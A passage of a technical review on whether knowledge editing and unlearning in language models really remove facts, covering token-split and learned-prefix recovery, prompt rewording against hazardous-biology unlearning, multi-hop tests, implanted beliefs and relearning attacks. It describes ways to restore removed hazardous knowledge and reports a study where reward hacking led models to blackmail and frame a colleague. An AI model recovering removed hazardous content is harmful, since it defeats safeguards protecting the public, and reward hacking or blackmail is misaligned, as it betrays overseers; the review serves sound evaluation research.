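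Unusual splits also confuse unedited models, so 38.6% is hard to interpret without a baseline from before the edit. Baser and colleagues give one for MEMIT on the questions about real authors. Before the edit, Llama 3 answered correctly on 70.1% of the unusual splits. After it, the model still gave that answer on 43.8% of them, gave the new answer on about 30%, and gave neither on 26.5%. The edit therefore reduced the number of splits that produced the old answer by only a little over a third.

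This comparison shows how much an edit changes, but not how much of what remains is stored knowledge. A model that had never learned Darrieux's mother tongue might still guess French from her name. The study did not include a model retrained without these facts, which would show how often such guesses succeed.

The worked example of keys and values suggests an explanation. A different split gives the name a different key, and if that key overlaps too little with the edited one, the MLP returns mostly the old value. If so, the splits that stay closest to the normal one internally should be the most likely to give the new answer. But in the MEMIT case, the splits that gave the old answer were the closer ones. This does not refute the explanation, because Baser and colleagues measured closeness on the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, not on the keys themselves. It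 does suggest that other factors matter besides overlap between keys.

A person who doesn't know the old answer can still recover it this way. Baser and colleagues built a search that finds splits at a suitable internal distance from the normal one, discards those that give the model's current answer, and takes the most common answer among the rest. This answer matched the original for 60.9% of the edited or unlearned facts, and the original was among the five most common answers for 74.5%. The same approach can also identify which facts someone has changed, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 84.2%.

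The search requires control over how the text is split into tokens and access to the model's activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has both. A hosted service that accepts only text would normally split it into tokens itself, so this weakness matters mainly for models whose weights are public.

### What a sturdier edit costs

An engineer can edit the unusual splits too. Baser and colleagues tried this with MEMIT on Llama 3. After each edit, they searched for a split that still gave the old answer, applied MEMIT to that split, and searched again. They also tried fine-tuning all the model's weights on the new response. They measured the damage by how far the probabilities of the correct answers to neighbouring facts shifted, relative to the shift after a single MEMIT edit.

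| Change to the model | Splits that recover the old answer | Shift in neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, once | 32% | 1.0 |
| MEMIT, two rounds | 14% | 3.3 |
| MEMIT, three rounds | 9% | 6.7 |
| MEMIT, four rounds | 4% | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8% | 5.2 |

Recovery of the old answer fell by seven-eighths over four rounds, but disturbance to other facts grew more than eightfold. Fine-tuning did slightly better than three rounds of MEMIT on both measures, which weakens the case that MEMIT is precise.

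The researchers chose 1,000 pairs of facts that the model represents in very similar ways, so the damage to a typical unrelated fact may be smaller. Still, one would expect a trade-off of this kind when keys overlap, because an edit that covers more of the keys for one fact will also reach more of the keys for its neighbours.

### One prefix for a thousand facts

Searching for a new split for each fact takes many runs of the model. Several of the same researchers then looked for a single addition to the prompt that would work for every edited fact. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents their method, MEMENTO, which learns 16 vectors that go in front of the question's embeddings and need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts the vectors to make the old answer likely, to make it more likely than the new one, and to bring the edited model's output close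 to the original's. It also penalizes changes in how the model continues unrelated text. The edited model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers trained the prefix on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others. Across five editing methods and three models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), it recovered 80% of the facts it had not been trained on, so it cannot simply contain those answers. On Llama 3, prefixes trained against one editing method also recovered between 78% and 83% of facts changed by the others.

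Recovery here means that the edited model's most likely next token matches the original model's. The count may therefore include facts on which the edit had failed from the start. Such failures made up between 3% and 15% of the test facts, depending on the model and the method, so they can account for only a small part of the 80%.

Using a prefix of vectors requires access to the model's embeddings, so Baser and colleagues also searched for a prefix made of ordinary text. The text prefix recovered 49% of the facts on average (range 43% to 56%). Once found, such a prefix works through any interface that accepts a prompt. Finding one is harder, because the search uses gradients from the edited model and a set of facts whose old answers are known. An ordinary user would not find one by chance, but a developer who has kept the original model could produce one to audit an edit before release.

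In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues measured the size of the vector that the weight change adds at the subject's last token in each edited layer. The vector prefix reduced the total across these layers by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. In terms of the worked example, the prefix moves the key away from the directions that the edit changed, and much of the edit then has no effect. The original answer then gains probability in about the same later layers as in the unedited model.

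The models' internal states also become more similar with the prefix. The final-layer vectors of the edited and unedited Llama 3 models had a cosine similarity of 0.66 without the prefix and 0.987 when both models received it (identical directions would give 1).

The reduced effect of the edit cannot fully explain the recovery, because the reduction was about as large for the facts that the prefix failed to bring back. The prefix also improved factual recall in unedited models, so it must do something besides cancelling edits. The three models are small, and two are also old, so the 80% recovery rate may not carry over to current large models. Within those limits, MEMENTO is better evidence of suppression than the tests with added text, because the prefix brought back four facts in five without supplying the answers or changing the weights. The result is also slightly better than the one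 Holmov and colleagues obtained by masking the edited weights.

### Rewording after unlearning

Unlearning doesn't teach the model a new answer that an unusual prompt could weaken, so the prompt has to get around whatever stops the model from using the unlearned content. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They rewrote the questions as conversations and poems, removed or replaced technical terms, translated them, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

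One method, ELM (erasure of language memory), failed badly. It cut the Zephyr model's accuracy on the questions from 66.5% to about 30%, where guessing would give 25%. One kind of filler text raised accuracy to 57.3%, restoring more than three-quarters of the original model's lead over guessing. In three other models treated with ELM, the same filler raised accuracy to between 47% and 59%. The text had nothing to do with biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. Jang and colleagues do not know why the filler worked, but suggest that the way it splits into tokens may disrupt the suppression.

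RMU resisted rewording much better. After RMU, Zephyr's accuracy stayed between 26% and 34% on all the reworded questions, compared with 31% on the originals. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) and RR (representation rerouting) were similarly stable, and all three methods left the models' general ability about the same. TAR (tamper attack resistance), GradDiff, RepNoise, and RMU combined with adversarial training also resisted rewording. But those models did worse on a test of general knowledge, so they may have resisted partly because they had lost general ability.

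The Zephyr model treated with RMU gave a valid answer, one of the four letters, to only about 40% of the original questions, and about 40% of those answers were correct, well above chance. For the other questions, the letter the model scored highest was correct about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing. RMU seems to disrupt the model's response to most of the questions and leave some knowledge usable on the rest. Jang and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to pick out the correct answers. The probes found nothing meaningful after RMU, but they succeeded after ELM once the filler text was present.

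Even if a model refuses to answer the questions it was trained to forget, someone querying it may be able to work out what those questions were. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train a model to refuse. Using only queries and the data that the model was meant to keep, they identified every forgotten subject and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts.

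The harder the testers tried to break RMU, the more reassuring its stability is. ELM also looked stable under most of the rewordings. Its accuracy on Zephyr stayed at around 30% when questions were translated, put into verse or stripped of technical terms, so a tester who tried only those rewordings would have passed it. Jang and colleagues used a fixed list of prompts and did not optimize them against a particular model. Baser and colleagues optimized their prompts, but only against edits. Neither study shows whether a prefix trained against RMU would bring the answers back.

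## Does the model reason from the new belief or the old one?

If a model has really changed its belief about a fact, its answers to questions that depend on that fact should change too. Edited models often fail this test. In recent results, models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit gave the answer that follows from the edit on only 4% to 31% of multi-hop questions. Models do much better when they are trained on many documents that assume the new fact, although the old association can still affect what they learn later.

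### A two-step question

In a made-up case, a model has learned that Alice Reed is chief executive of a company called Norvane, that Reed was born in Leeds, and that Ben Ortiz was born in Porto. An engineer edits the model to replace Reed with Ortiz as chief executive. A tester then asks, "Where was the chief executive of Norvane born?" The answer "Porto" follows from the edit, while "Leeds" suggests that the model reasoned from the old belief.

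To answer "Porto" without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to find both the chief executive and that person's birthplace in a single pass through its layers. ROME and MEMIT add a value at the name "Norvane" that makes "Ortiz" likely after "The chief executive of Norvane is". They optimize the value only for that, and later layers may be unable to use it to find where Ortiz was born. Unedited parts of the network may also still connect Norvane with Reed, and Reed with Leeds.

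An edit to the other fact can fail because of which layer it changes. Suppose the engineer leaves Reed in charge and edits layer 6 to change Reed's birthplace to Lyon. The edit works when the prompt contains the name "Alice Reed", because layer 6 then receives the key for that name. The question about Norvane's chief executive doesn't contain her name. If the model identifies Reed only around layer 15, layer 6 has already run, and activations never flow back to an earlier layer within a pass. The edited weights then have no effect, and a later layer that also holds the old birthplace can supply "Leeds".

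Writing out the intermediate step avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Norvane's chief executive is Alice Reed", the name is part of the text, and layer 6 processes it like any other name. Visible reasoning can therefore help an edit, but it also gives the model more chances to state facts that conflict with the edit.

### Questions that combine several facts

MQuAKE, a dataset that Zhong, Wu and colleagues released in 2023, made multi-hop questions a standard test of editing. Each question combines two to four facts, and the edited fact can come at any step. RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues published in 2024, tests more kinds of consequences and also checks whether other facts about the edited subject remain intact.

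*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested current methods on MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The table shows how often the final answer agreed with the edit.

| Method | Llama, two facts | Llama, four facts | Qwen, two facts | Qwen, four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
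| No edit | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| MEMIT | 10.3% | 3.5% | 31.3% | 18.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 5.0% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| CODE | 67.0% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| CaKE | 69.3% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The scoring is generous, since a model passes if it answers any one of three wordings of a question correctly. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the models edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit did badly even when they could write out the intermediate steps. On the two-fact questions, the Llama model edited with AlphaEdit got 41.9% of the individual facts right but only 14.0% of the final answers.

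CaKE trains the model on extra multi-hop examples. This works well on the questions but can do serious damage. After 90 edits, the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had dropped from 72.0% to 39.4%. With CODE, which Li and colleagues introduced, the score was 71.7%.

For each edit, CODE has another language model write a short news article that explains why the answer changed. The unedited model answers questions with this article in its prompt. CODE trains a copy of the model on the best of those answers. The copy then writes its own responses without the article, and further training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the model with the article in its prompt.

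This procedure gets the model to reason from the new fact, but it is not designed to erase the old one. One edit changed cricket's country of origin from England to Australia. When asked about it, the model trained with CODE generated an explanation in which newly found colonial documents predate the records from England. The model had clearly kept the link between cricket and England, since it used that link to explain the change.

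### Edited models that contradict themselves

Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gives the new answer, then contradicts it and ends with a different one. For example, a model given the cricket edit through AdaLoRA, a form of fine-tuning, wrote that the game began in Australia and then that it "was actually created in England".

Li and colleagues looked for such reversals with two kinds of prompt. One asked the question and requested step-by-step reasoning. The other listed the old and new answers and asked the model to choose between them and describe the subject. The step-by-step prompts alone produced reversals in 4.1% to 29.3% of edits to the Llama model, depending on the editing method. With both kinds of prompt, the rate was 47.3% for AdaLoRA and close to 30% for AlphaEdit. CODE's rates ranged from 4.4% to 11.9% across the two models.

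These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would see a contradiction. Li and colleagues tried several prompts on each edit and counted the edit if any response contained a reversal. They also left out edits for which the model never gave the new answer. And the side-by-side prompt names the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the prompt, as in the tests that add text before the question.

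In a further experiment, Li and colleagues started an unedited model's response with "The answer is" followed by the false answer, and let it continue. The Qwen model contradicted this opening in 95.6% of cases, but in only 6.6% when the prompt included the explanatory article. They conclude that any edit of an isolated fact will clash with the model's existing knowledge. But the unedited model still had the old fact in full, so it was correcting an error inserted into its response. Qwen models edited with MEMIT or AlphaEdit contradicted themselves in only about 30% of two-fact cases, which suggests that those edits change more than the first words of the answer.

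When a model's weights have been edited, visible reasoning often exposes old content that a direct answer would not. Every edit counted in the step-by-step results had produced the new answer, so a tester who stopped reading there would have missed the later reversals. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same model might have answered differently if told to reply in one word.

Old content also appeared in longer answers after edits to public figures' opinions. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, used ROME to reverse models' account of Kamala Harris's position on gun ownership. The edited Mistral model output that Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then cited her work on a bill to ban assault weapons. A Llama model with the same edit gave the new position and no evidence. But when the prompt explicitly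 demanded evidence, edited models could produce evidence that fitted the false position. Asking for reasons can therefore elicit invented support for the new belief as well as traces of the old one.

### Working back to the old fact

A tester can also recover an old fact by asking separate questions about related facts. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school in a Llama 3 model from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world. The model answered "Ilvermorny" to the direct question. But it could still answer "Gryffindor" when asked which house Harry belongs to, and "Hogwarts" when asked where Gryffindor is. The researchers had identified 100 such chains of one to five questions, and 80 still led to Hogwarts after the edit.

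The paper's score, indirect fact recovery, compares each chain before and after the edit. It multiplies the probabilities of the original answer at each step, then divides the product after the edit by the product before it. If the edit lowers the probability of "Gryffindor" from 1 to 0.8 and leaves "Hogwarts" at 1, the chain scores 0.8. The overall score is an average that weights a chain of n questions by 1/√n, so shorter chains count more. AlphaEdit scored 0.78 in the Harry Potter case, on a scale where 0 means no chain works and 1 means the edit made no difference.

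This result shows that the edited model's beliefs are inconsistent, since it places Harry at one school and his house at another. It doesn't show that the edited association survives in the weights, because Gryffindor's link to Hogwarts is a separate fact that nobody tried to remove. A model retrained without any mention of Harry's school, but with his house, would also lead the tester to Hogwarts. The distinction may matter little to someone trying to remove private information, because the tester gets the answer either way.

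Across the full benchmark of 1,406 chains, ROME had a much lower recovery score than AlphaEdit on Llama 3 (0.13 against 0.51). It also did more damage to related facts, which kept 0.69 of their original probability on average, compared with 0.89 for AlphaEdit. The two measures partly conflict because the list of facts to preserve covers related facts about anything except the edited subject. It can therefore include Gryffindor's link to Hogwarts, which is also a step in the chains. To do well on both measures, an edit would have to change other facts about Harry, such as his house.

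Neither editing nor unlearning reliably changes the right set of related facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the editing method AlphaEdit and the unlearning method ReLearn on 13 models with up to 123 billion parameters. Editing sometimes spread too far, especially when the target was a broad concept, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond the target.

### Indirect questions after unlearning

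Unlearning does not give the model a new fact to reason from, so the test is whether it still uses the old one to answer indirect questions. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set two requirements in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. The first, path consistency, is that the model cannot access the fact through any line of reasoning a question calls for. The second, recovery robustness, is that a tester cannot restore the fact without supplying new information.

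The questions for path consistency follow six logical patterns. One is an ordinary chain of facts, such as asking on which continent a person held citizenship without naming the country. Others require the model to eliminate alternatives, apply a general rule, or reason backwards from a false consequence. Forget quality is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed, so 100% means no correct answers remain, and a negative value means accuracy rose.

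The tests covered six unlearning methods on a Llama model and two larger Qwen models. Ordinary chains were not consistently harder to unlearn than direct questions. Forget quality was lower for chains in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and method, and higher in the other 8. Gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors (which subtract the weight changes produced by training on the unwanted content) did worse on elimination questions. After NPO, the Llama model's forget quality was 71.9% on direct questions but 31.4% on elimination questions. A method that shifts the model's attention away from key tokens had a forget quality of −54.8% on questions that apply a general rule, which means the model answered them better than before unlearning.

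To test whether removed answers could return, Qian and colleagues repeated the key words of a question, stored the weights at lower precision, or sampled each token from the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Sampling restored 49.2% of the direct answers that NPO had removed from the Llama model and 59.1% of the multi-hop answers. The recovery rate was higher for multi-hop answers than for direct ones in 14 of the 18 combinations.

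Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning mainly blocks direct retrieval and leaves the deeper relations between facts in place. Guessing could explain part of the difference, because there are far fewer continents than countries and a random guess at the continent is more likely to be right. Forget quality has a similar problem, since it compares the altered model only with the original and not with a retrained reference model.

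RMU was less effective here than on hazardous biology, where it strongly resisted reworded questions. On the Llama model, it removed only 22.0% of the accuracy on direct questions, and sampling restored 73.5% of the answers it had removed. The benchmark covers general facts, which may be harder for RMU to separate from the model's other knowledge than a technical field with its own vocabulary. RMU preserved 99.2% of the model's general reasoning ability, while PALU, the method that best resisted recovery on this model, cut that ability roughly in half.

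### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues, who implanted the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, set three criteria for belief. The model should use the claim in distant tasks, maintain it under scrutiny and debate, and represent it internally in the same way as things it already treats as true. They tested 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared AlphaEdit with a persuasive instruction at the start of the prompt and with a training method called synthetic document finetuning.

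This last method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes roughly 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The engineer trains the target model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model does not bring up the claim everywhere.

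Applying a false claim in distant contexts isn't enough to show that a model believes it. Models given the instruction in their prompt applied the false claims when writing code and making estimates, much as the trained models did. But they often gave the claims up when told to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against them. AlphaEdit did poorly on tests of both applying the claims and keeping them when challenged.

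The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method is designed to change single links between a subject and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into one-sentence edits, some with long and awkward subjects. They also tried many more rewrites of each sentence, but this didn't consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit therefore seems to do poorly because of the kind of change it makes, though it might do better on a simpler belief.

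Models trained on the documents mostly stood by their claims through four turns of debate, and some tried to persuade their opponent. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense had little effect. Even warnings at the top of each training document that its contents were false did little to stop models from adopting plausible claims.

The beliefs that failed to take hold contradicted basic knowledge. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems. Yet when asked what was false in a text that asserted the law, it correctly picked out the law. The old belief was still there and determined its answer in that setting. On most tests, the probability that the original model gave to each false claim explained about 60% of the variation in how firmly training implanted the claims.

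The researchers trained linear probes on the model's internal representations of ordinary true and false statements. These probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the least plausible claims. A stricter probe, trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Slocum and colleagues note that a probe may pick up side effects of the training documents, so detecting a claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it.

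In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on these beliefs, and the model switched between the old and new beliefs in at most 10% of responses. One response mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Visible reasoning can thus reveal that the old fact remains in the weights even when the answer follows the new belief.

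### When a user keeps objecting

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether a model keeps asserting an implanted claim when a user objects. After a small Qwen model had answered, the user asked whether it was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted its answer. The model passed only if it still asserted the claim at the end. It passed more often when trained on documents about a single claim than when trained to accept any claim placed in a special part of the prompt.

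Models trained on documents about one false claim held it firmly, but they also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the alternative kept most of this ability. Locality tests that cover only neighbouring facts could miss this change.

If an edited model abandons its new answer when challenged, that is also weak evidence that the old belief survives. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that questioning a correct answer, without offering a reason or an alternative, makes models abandon it. The edited model may have the same tendency, so testers should also challenge it on facts that nobody edited.

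The same study found that challenging a model does not correct its wrong answers. If an edited model returns to the old answer after a challenge that names neither the old answer nor the new one, that would therefore be better evidence that the old answer survives, because models with ordinary errors rarely change their answers this way. Cao and colleagues' challenge cannot provide this evidence, because it states the politician's original position before asking the model to defend the edited one.

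### A belief that passed the tests but failed in training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief also guides what a model learns later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before any tests run. Models that learn to do this in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Earlier work had found that training with a prompt that describes reward hacking as acceptable largely prevents this unrelated misbehavior.

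Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from a belief. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues indicated that the model had adopted the belief. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied that view in related tasks, held to it in debate, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

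The researchers then gave the model 103 programming problems with faulty tests and rewarded it for passing them, until it was hacking nearly every time. It also began to misbehave more in other settings. Training runs with the documents ended with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour that included blackmail and framing a colleague, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. The prompt that called hacking acceptable did prevent hacking from leading to other misbehaviour in models that had not seen the documents.

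A second set of documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances that the model did not already associate with it. Models trained on these documents did adopt the stances once they learned to hack. Document training could therefore add a new association that influenced later learning, but it did not override the existing association between reward hacking and misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suspect that the first set of documents even strengthened that existing association.

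The experiment concerns a judgement about behaviour, so beliefs about plain facts may be easier to replace. But it shows that a model can express a new belief across a wide range of conversations while an old association still determines how further training changes the model.

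## Do further training and compression bring removed content back?

Further training often brings unlearned content back, even when the new training data does not contain it. Storing the weights at lower precision can also bring it back, although content removed with some unlearning methods has stayed removed. Training an edited model on something else tends to weaken knowledge edits too, but the model does not always return to its old answer.

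### The relearning test

One way to test an unlearned model is to train it briefly on the removed text and see how quickly it recovers. To judge whether the recovery was fast, a tester needs to know how long a model that never knew the text would take to learn it, since the same training would teach that model too.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. Suppose an engineer makes a model unlearn the dates of several hundred twentieth-century events. A tester picks four-fifths of them at random, trains the model on their dates, and asks about the remaining fifth. The date of one event is almost no help in working out the exact year of an unrelated one. If the model now gets the remaining dates right, they must have been in its weights all along, and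 the training only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

Behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the model's weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger's example is the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the original training would have produced slightly different weights, and complete unlearning would leave no sign of that difference. Accuracy on the held-out facts serves as a practical substitute for this quantity.

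Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: RMU, training on random incorrect answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Three of their datasets covered event dates, general knowledge and hazardous subjects, all of which the model had learned in pretraining. They filtered the hazardous questions so that no two relied on the same fact. For general knowledge, they took the retraining and test questions from different subjects. The main results include only models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on other material.

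The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets. The rate includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much came back. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that had lost everything would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, and the model's lead over guessing would be a little over four-fifths of the original model's.

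Retraining still brought back most of the event dates even when the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

The control was a fourth dataset, of invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so retraining taught it little about the held-out ones. Deeb and Roger then taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and tried to unlearn them. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, close to what a model that had never learned the birthdays would achieve. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may make unlearning look more thorough than it is for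 facts from pretraining.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge that is certain to be in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then unlearned some of them with the first half frozen, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the removed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

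A low score on the test doesn't prove erasure. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't assess the removal of a skill such as programming.

Roger described the tested methods as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal" in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a blog post about the paper. One reader objected that the test may be too harsh. Cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a gap of a particular shape, and a little training on the subject could then restore everything. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill would give little protection against misuse. The objection is also weaker for exact dates, because if the gap determines the missing year, the model still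 contains the information.

### Relearning results in 2026

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to event dates and hazardous knowledge. It also points out a problem with reporting only how much accuracy retraining adds. Suppose one method leaves a model at 45% and another leaves it at 30%, and retraining takes both to 60%. The first method appears twice as robust because its model gains 15 points instead of 30, yet both models end up knowing the same amount. The paper therefore also compares models that had the same accuracy before retraining.

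Content removed by older methods still often returns with further training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that gradient ascent cut a Qwen model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, but brief retraining raised it to 61.0%, and somewhat longer retraining to 64.5%. After unlearning with the paper's own method, retraining still brought accuracy back to 58.4%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that retraining a Llama 3.1 model raised its scores on hazardous biology and cybersecurity by 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after a variant called Adaptive RMU. Some other models in that study regained little, but mainly because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities.

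Some of these gains may be new learning, if the questions overlapped as they did before Deeb and Roger filtered them.

When the retraining data includes the removed text, only a comparison with the retrained reference, which never saw that text, can separate recovery from new learning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison on TOFU. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the forgotten answers. The paper's own method slowed this down, but the treated model still picked up the answers more readily than a model that had never seen them. *BLADE* (2026) also reports that retraining on the forget set worsened the results of two newer methods, BLADE and PDU.

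*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained each model again on a tenth of the forget set and measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer from a short opening. Extraction strength stayed low throughout for the retrained reference model but rebounded after RMU. NPO ended lowest among the unlearning methods, and a version of NPO that makes structured changes to whole weight matrices stayed close to the reference. But extraction strength measures how easily a model reproduces text, and a model may retain a fact without being able to reproduce the sentence that stated it.

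In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the removed content came back for every method after enough retraining on data that included the forget set. After ten passes, extraction strength (at most 1) was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for the paper's own method. Any model will eventually learn text it is repeatedly trained on, so the relevant measure is how fast it does so compared with the reference.

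The same paper shows that badly chosen settings can easily make a model seem to resist retraining when it doesn't. If the retraining changed the weights too little, nothing came back from any model, and if it changed them too much, the models stopped working. One training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, even the one treated with RMU, whose removed content came back almost completely under other settings. A claim that a model resisted retraining therefore needs evidence that the same settings bring content back in some other model.

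### Retraining on harmless data

People fine-tune models for many ordinary purposes, so removed content could return without anyone trying to recover it. Earlier work with a benchmark called BLUR suggested that how much returns depends on the topic of the fine-tuning text. For example, after a model unlearned Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning it on text about Harry Potter restored more of the trivia than general text about wizards did, and the text about wizards restored more than meaningless filler.

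*Rethinking Benign Relearning* found two problems with that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set updated the model more times. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak. When the researchers gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books did.

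The researchers then compared retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same sentence structure. They used a Llama 2 model that had learned about the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset and then unlearned ten of them. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" The other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

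Although only the first set contained the missing names, retraining on the second restored more of them after each of the three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). At one stage of gradient ascent, the first set restored no names even after many updates, while the second restored some after a few. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but retraining on the second set brought all of them back.

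These names must have survived in the weights, because the authors are invented, the second set never mentions the missing names, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact full name. According to the paper, the names return because practice with other names restores the suppressed sentence pattern, "The author's full name is...". A similar effect might have contributed to Deeb and Roger's results, because their retraining and test questions were all multiple-choice.

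The evidence that sentence structure is the cause is weaker. The paper measures structural similarity by how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the second set's similarity to the target questions was 0.45 and the first set's was 0.23. But the second set also trains the model to give full names, while the first trains it to give other facts, so the kind of answer could matter as much as the wording. Testing full-name questions with very different wording would help separate the two effects.

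### A small network that moves back

Nobody can follow how unrelated training restores a fact in a large model, so *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* uses two-layer networks, whose weights researchers can read directly. Each network learns a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", in which each bracketed clause stands for a concept.

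The researchers made a network stop recognizing one clause while it still recognized the others, then trained it for up to 60 passes through new data. They counted the clause as recovered once the network recognized 80% of its examples. The table gives the median number of passes for clauses that shared no variables.

| Removal method | Retraining on the removed clause | Retraining only on other clauses |
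|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 passes | 37 passes, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 10 passes | 14 passes, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | 17 passes | No run recovered |

Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first, using only examples that leave out the removed clause. The second network's weights for that clause barely resembled the original ones, so it works somewhat like a retrained reference. Gradient ascent and task vectors, by contrast, left the weights pointing in almost the same direction as before.

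To see how the clause came back, the researchers compared the weight change during retraining with the change during removal. After task-vector removal and training on unrelated clauses, about 99% of the change for the removed clause lay along the line of the original removal. A random change in four dimensions would average about 42%, so random drift is not a good explanation. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two directions along the line, but the clause's return indicates that the weights were moving back.

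This result doesn't carry over easily to language models. The alignment was nearly as high for clauses that nobody had tried to remove, so it isn't specific to removed content. The variables in a clause also play identical roles, so removal and retraining may each change their weights by similar amounts. That would make the two changes parallel without any tendency to restore what is missing. The experiment shows that unrelated training can restore a concept when removal has left most of its structure intact, but not how often that happens in a model with billions of weights, where one weight may contribute to many facts.

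### What replaces an edit that fades

Further training can also erase an edit, which should make the old answer more likely to return. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, mostly commonsense reasoning questions. The table shows how often the models gave the new answer after 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains small added matrices and leaves the existing weights frozen.

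| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
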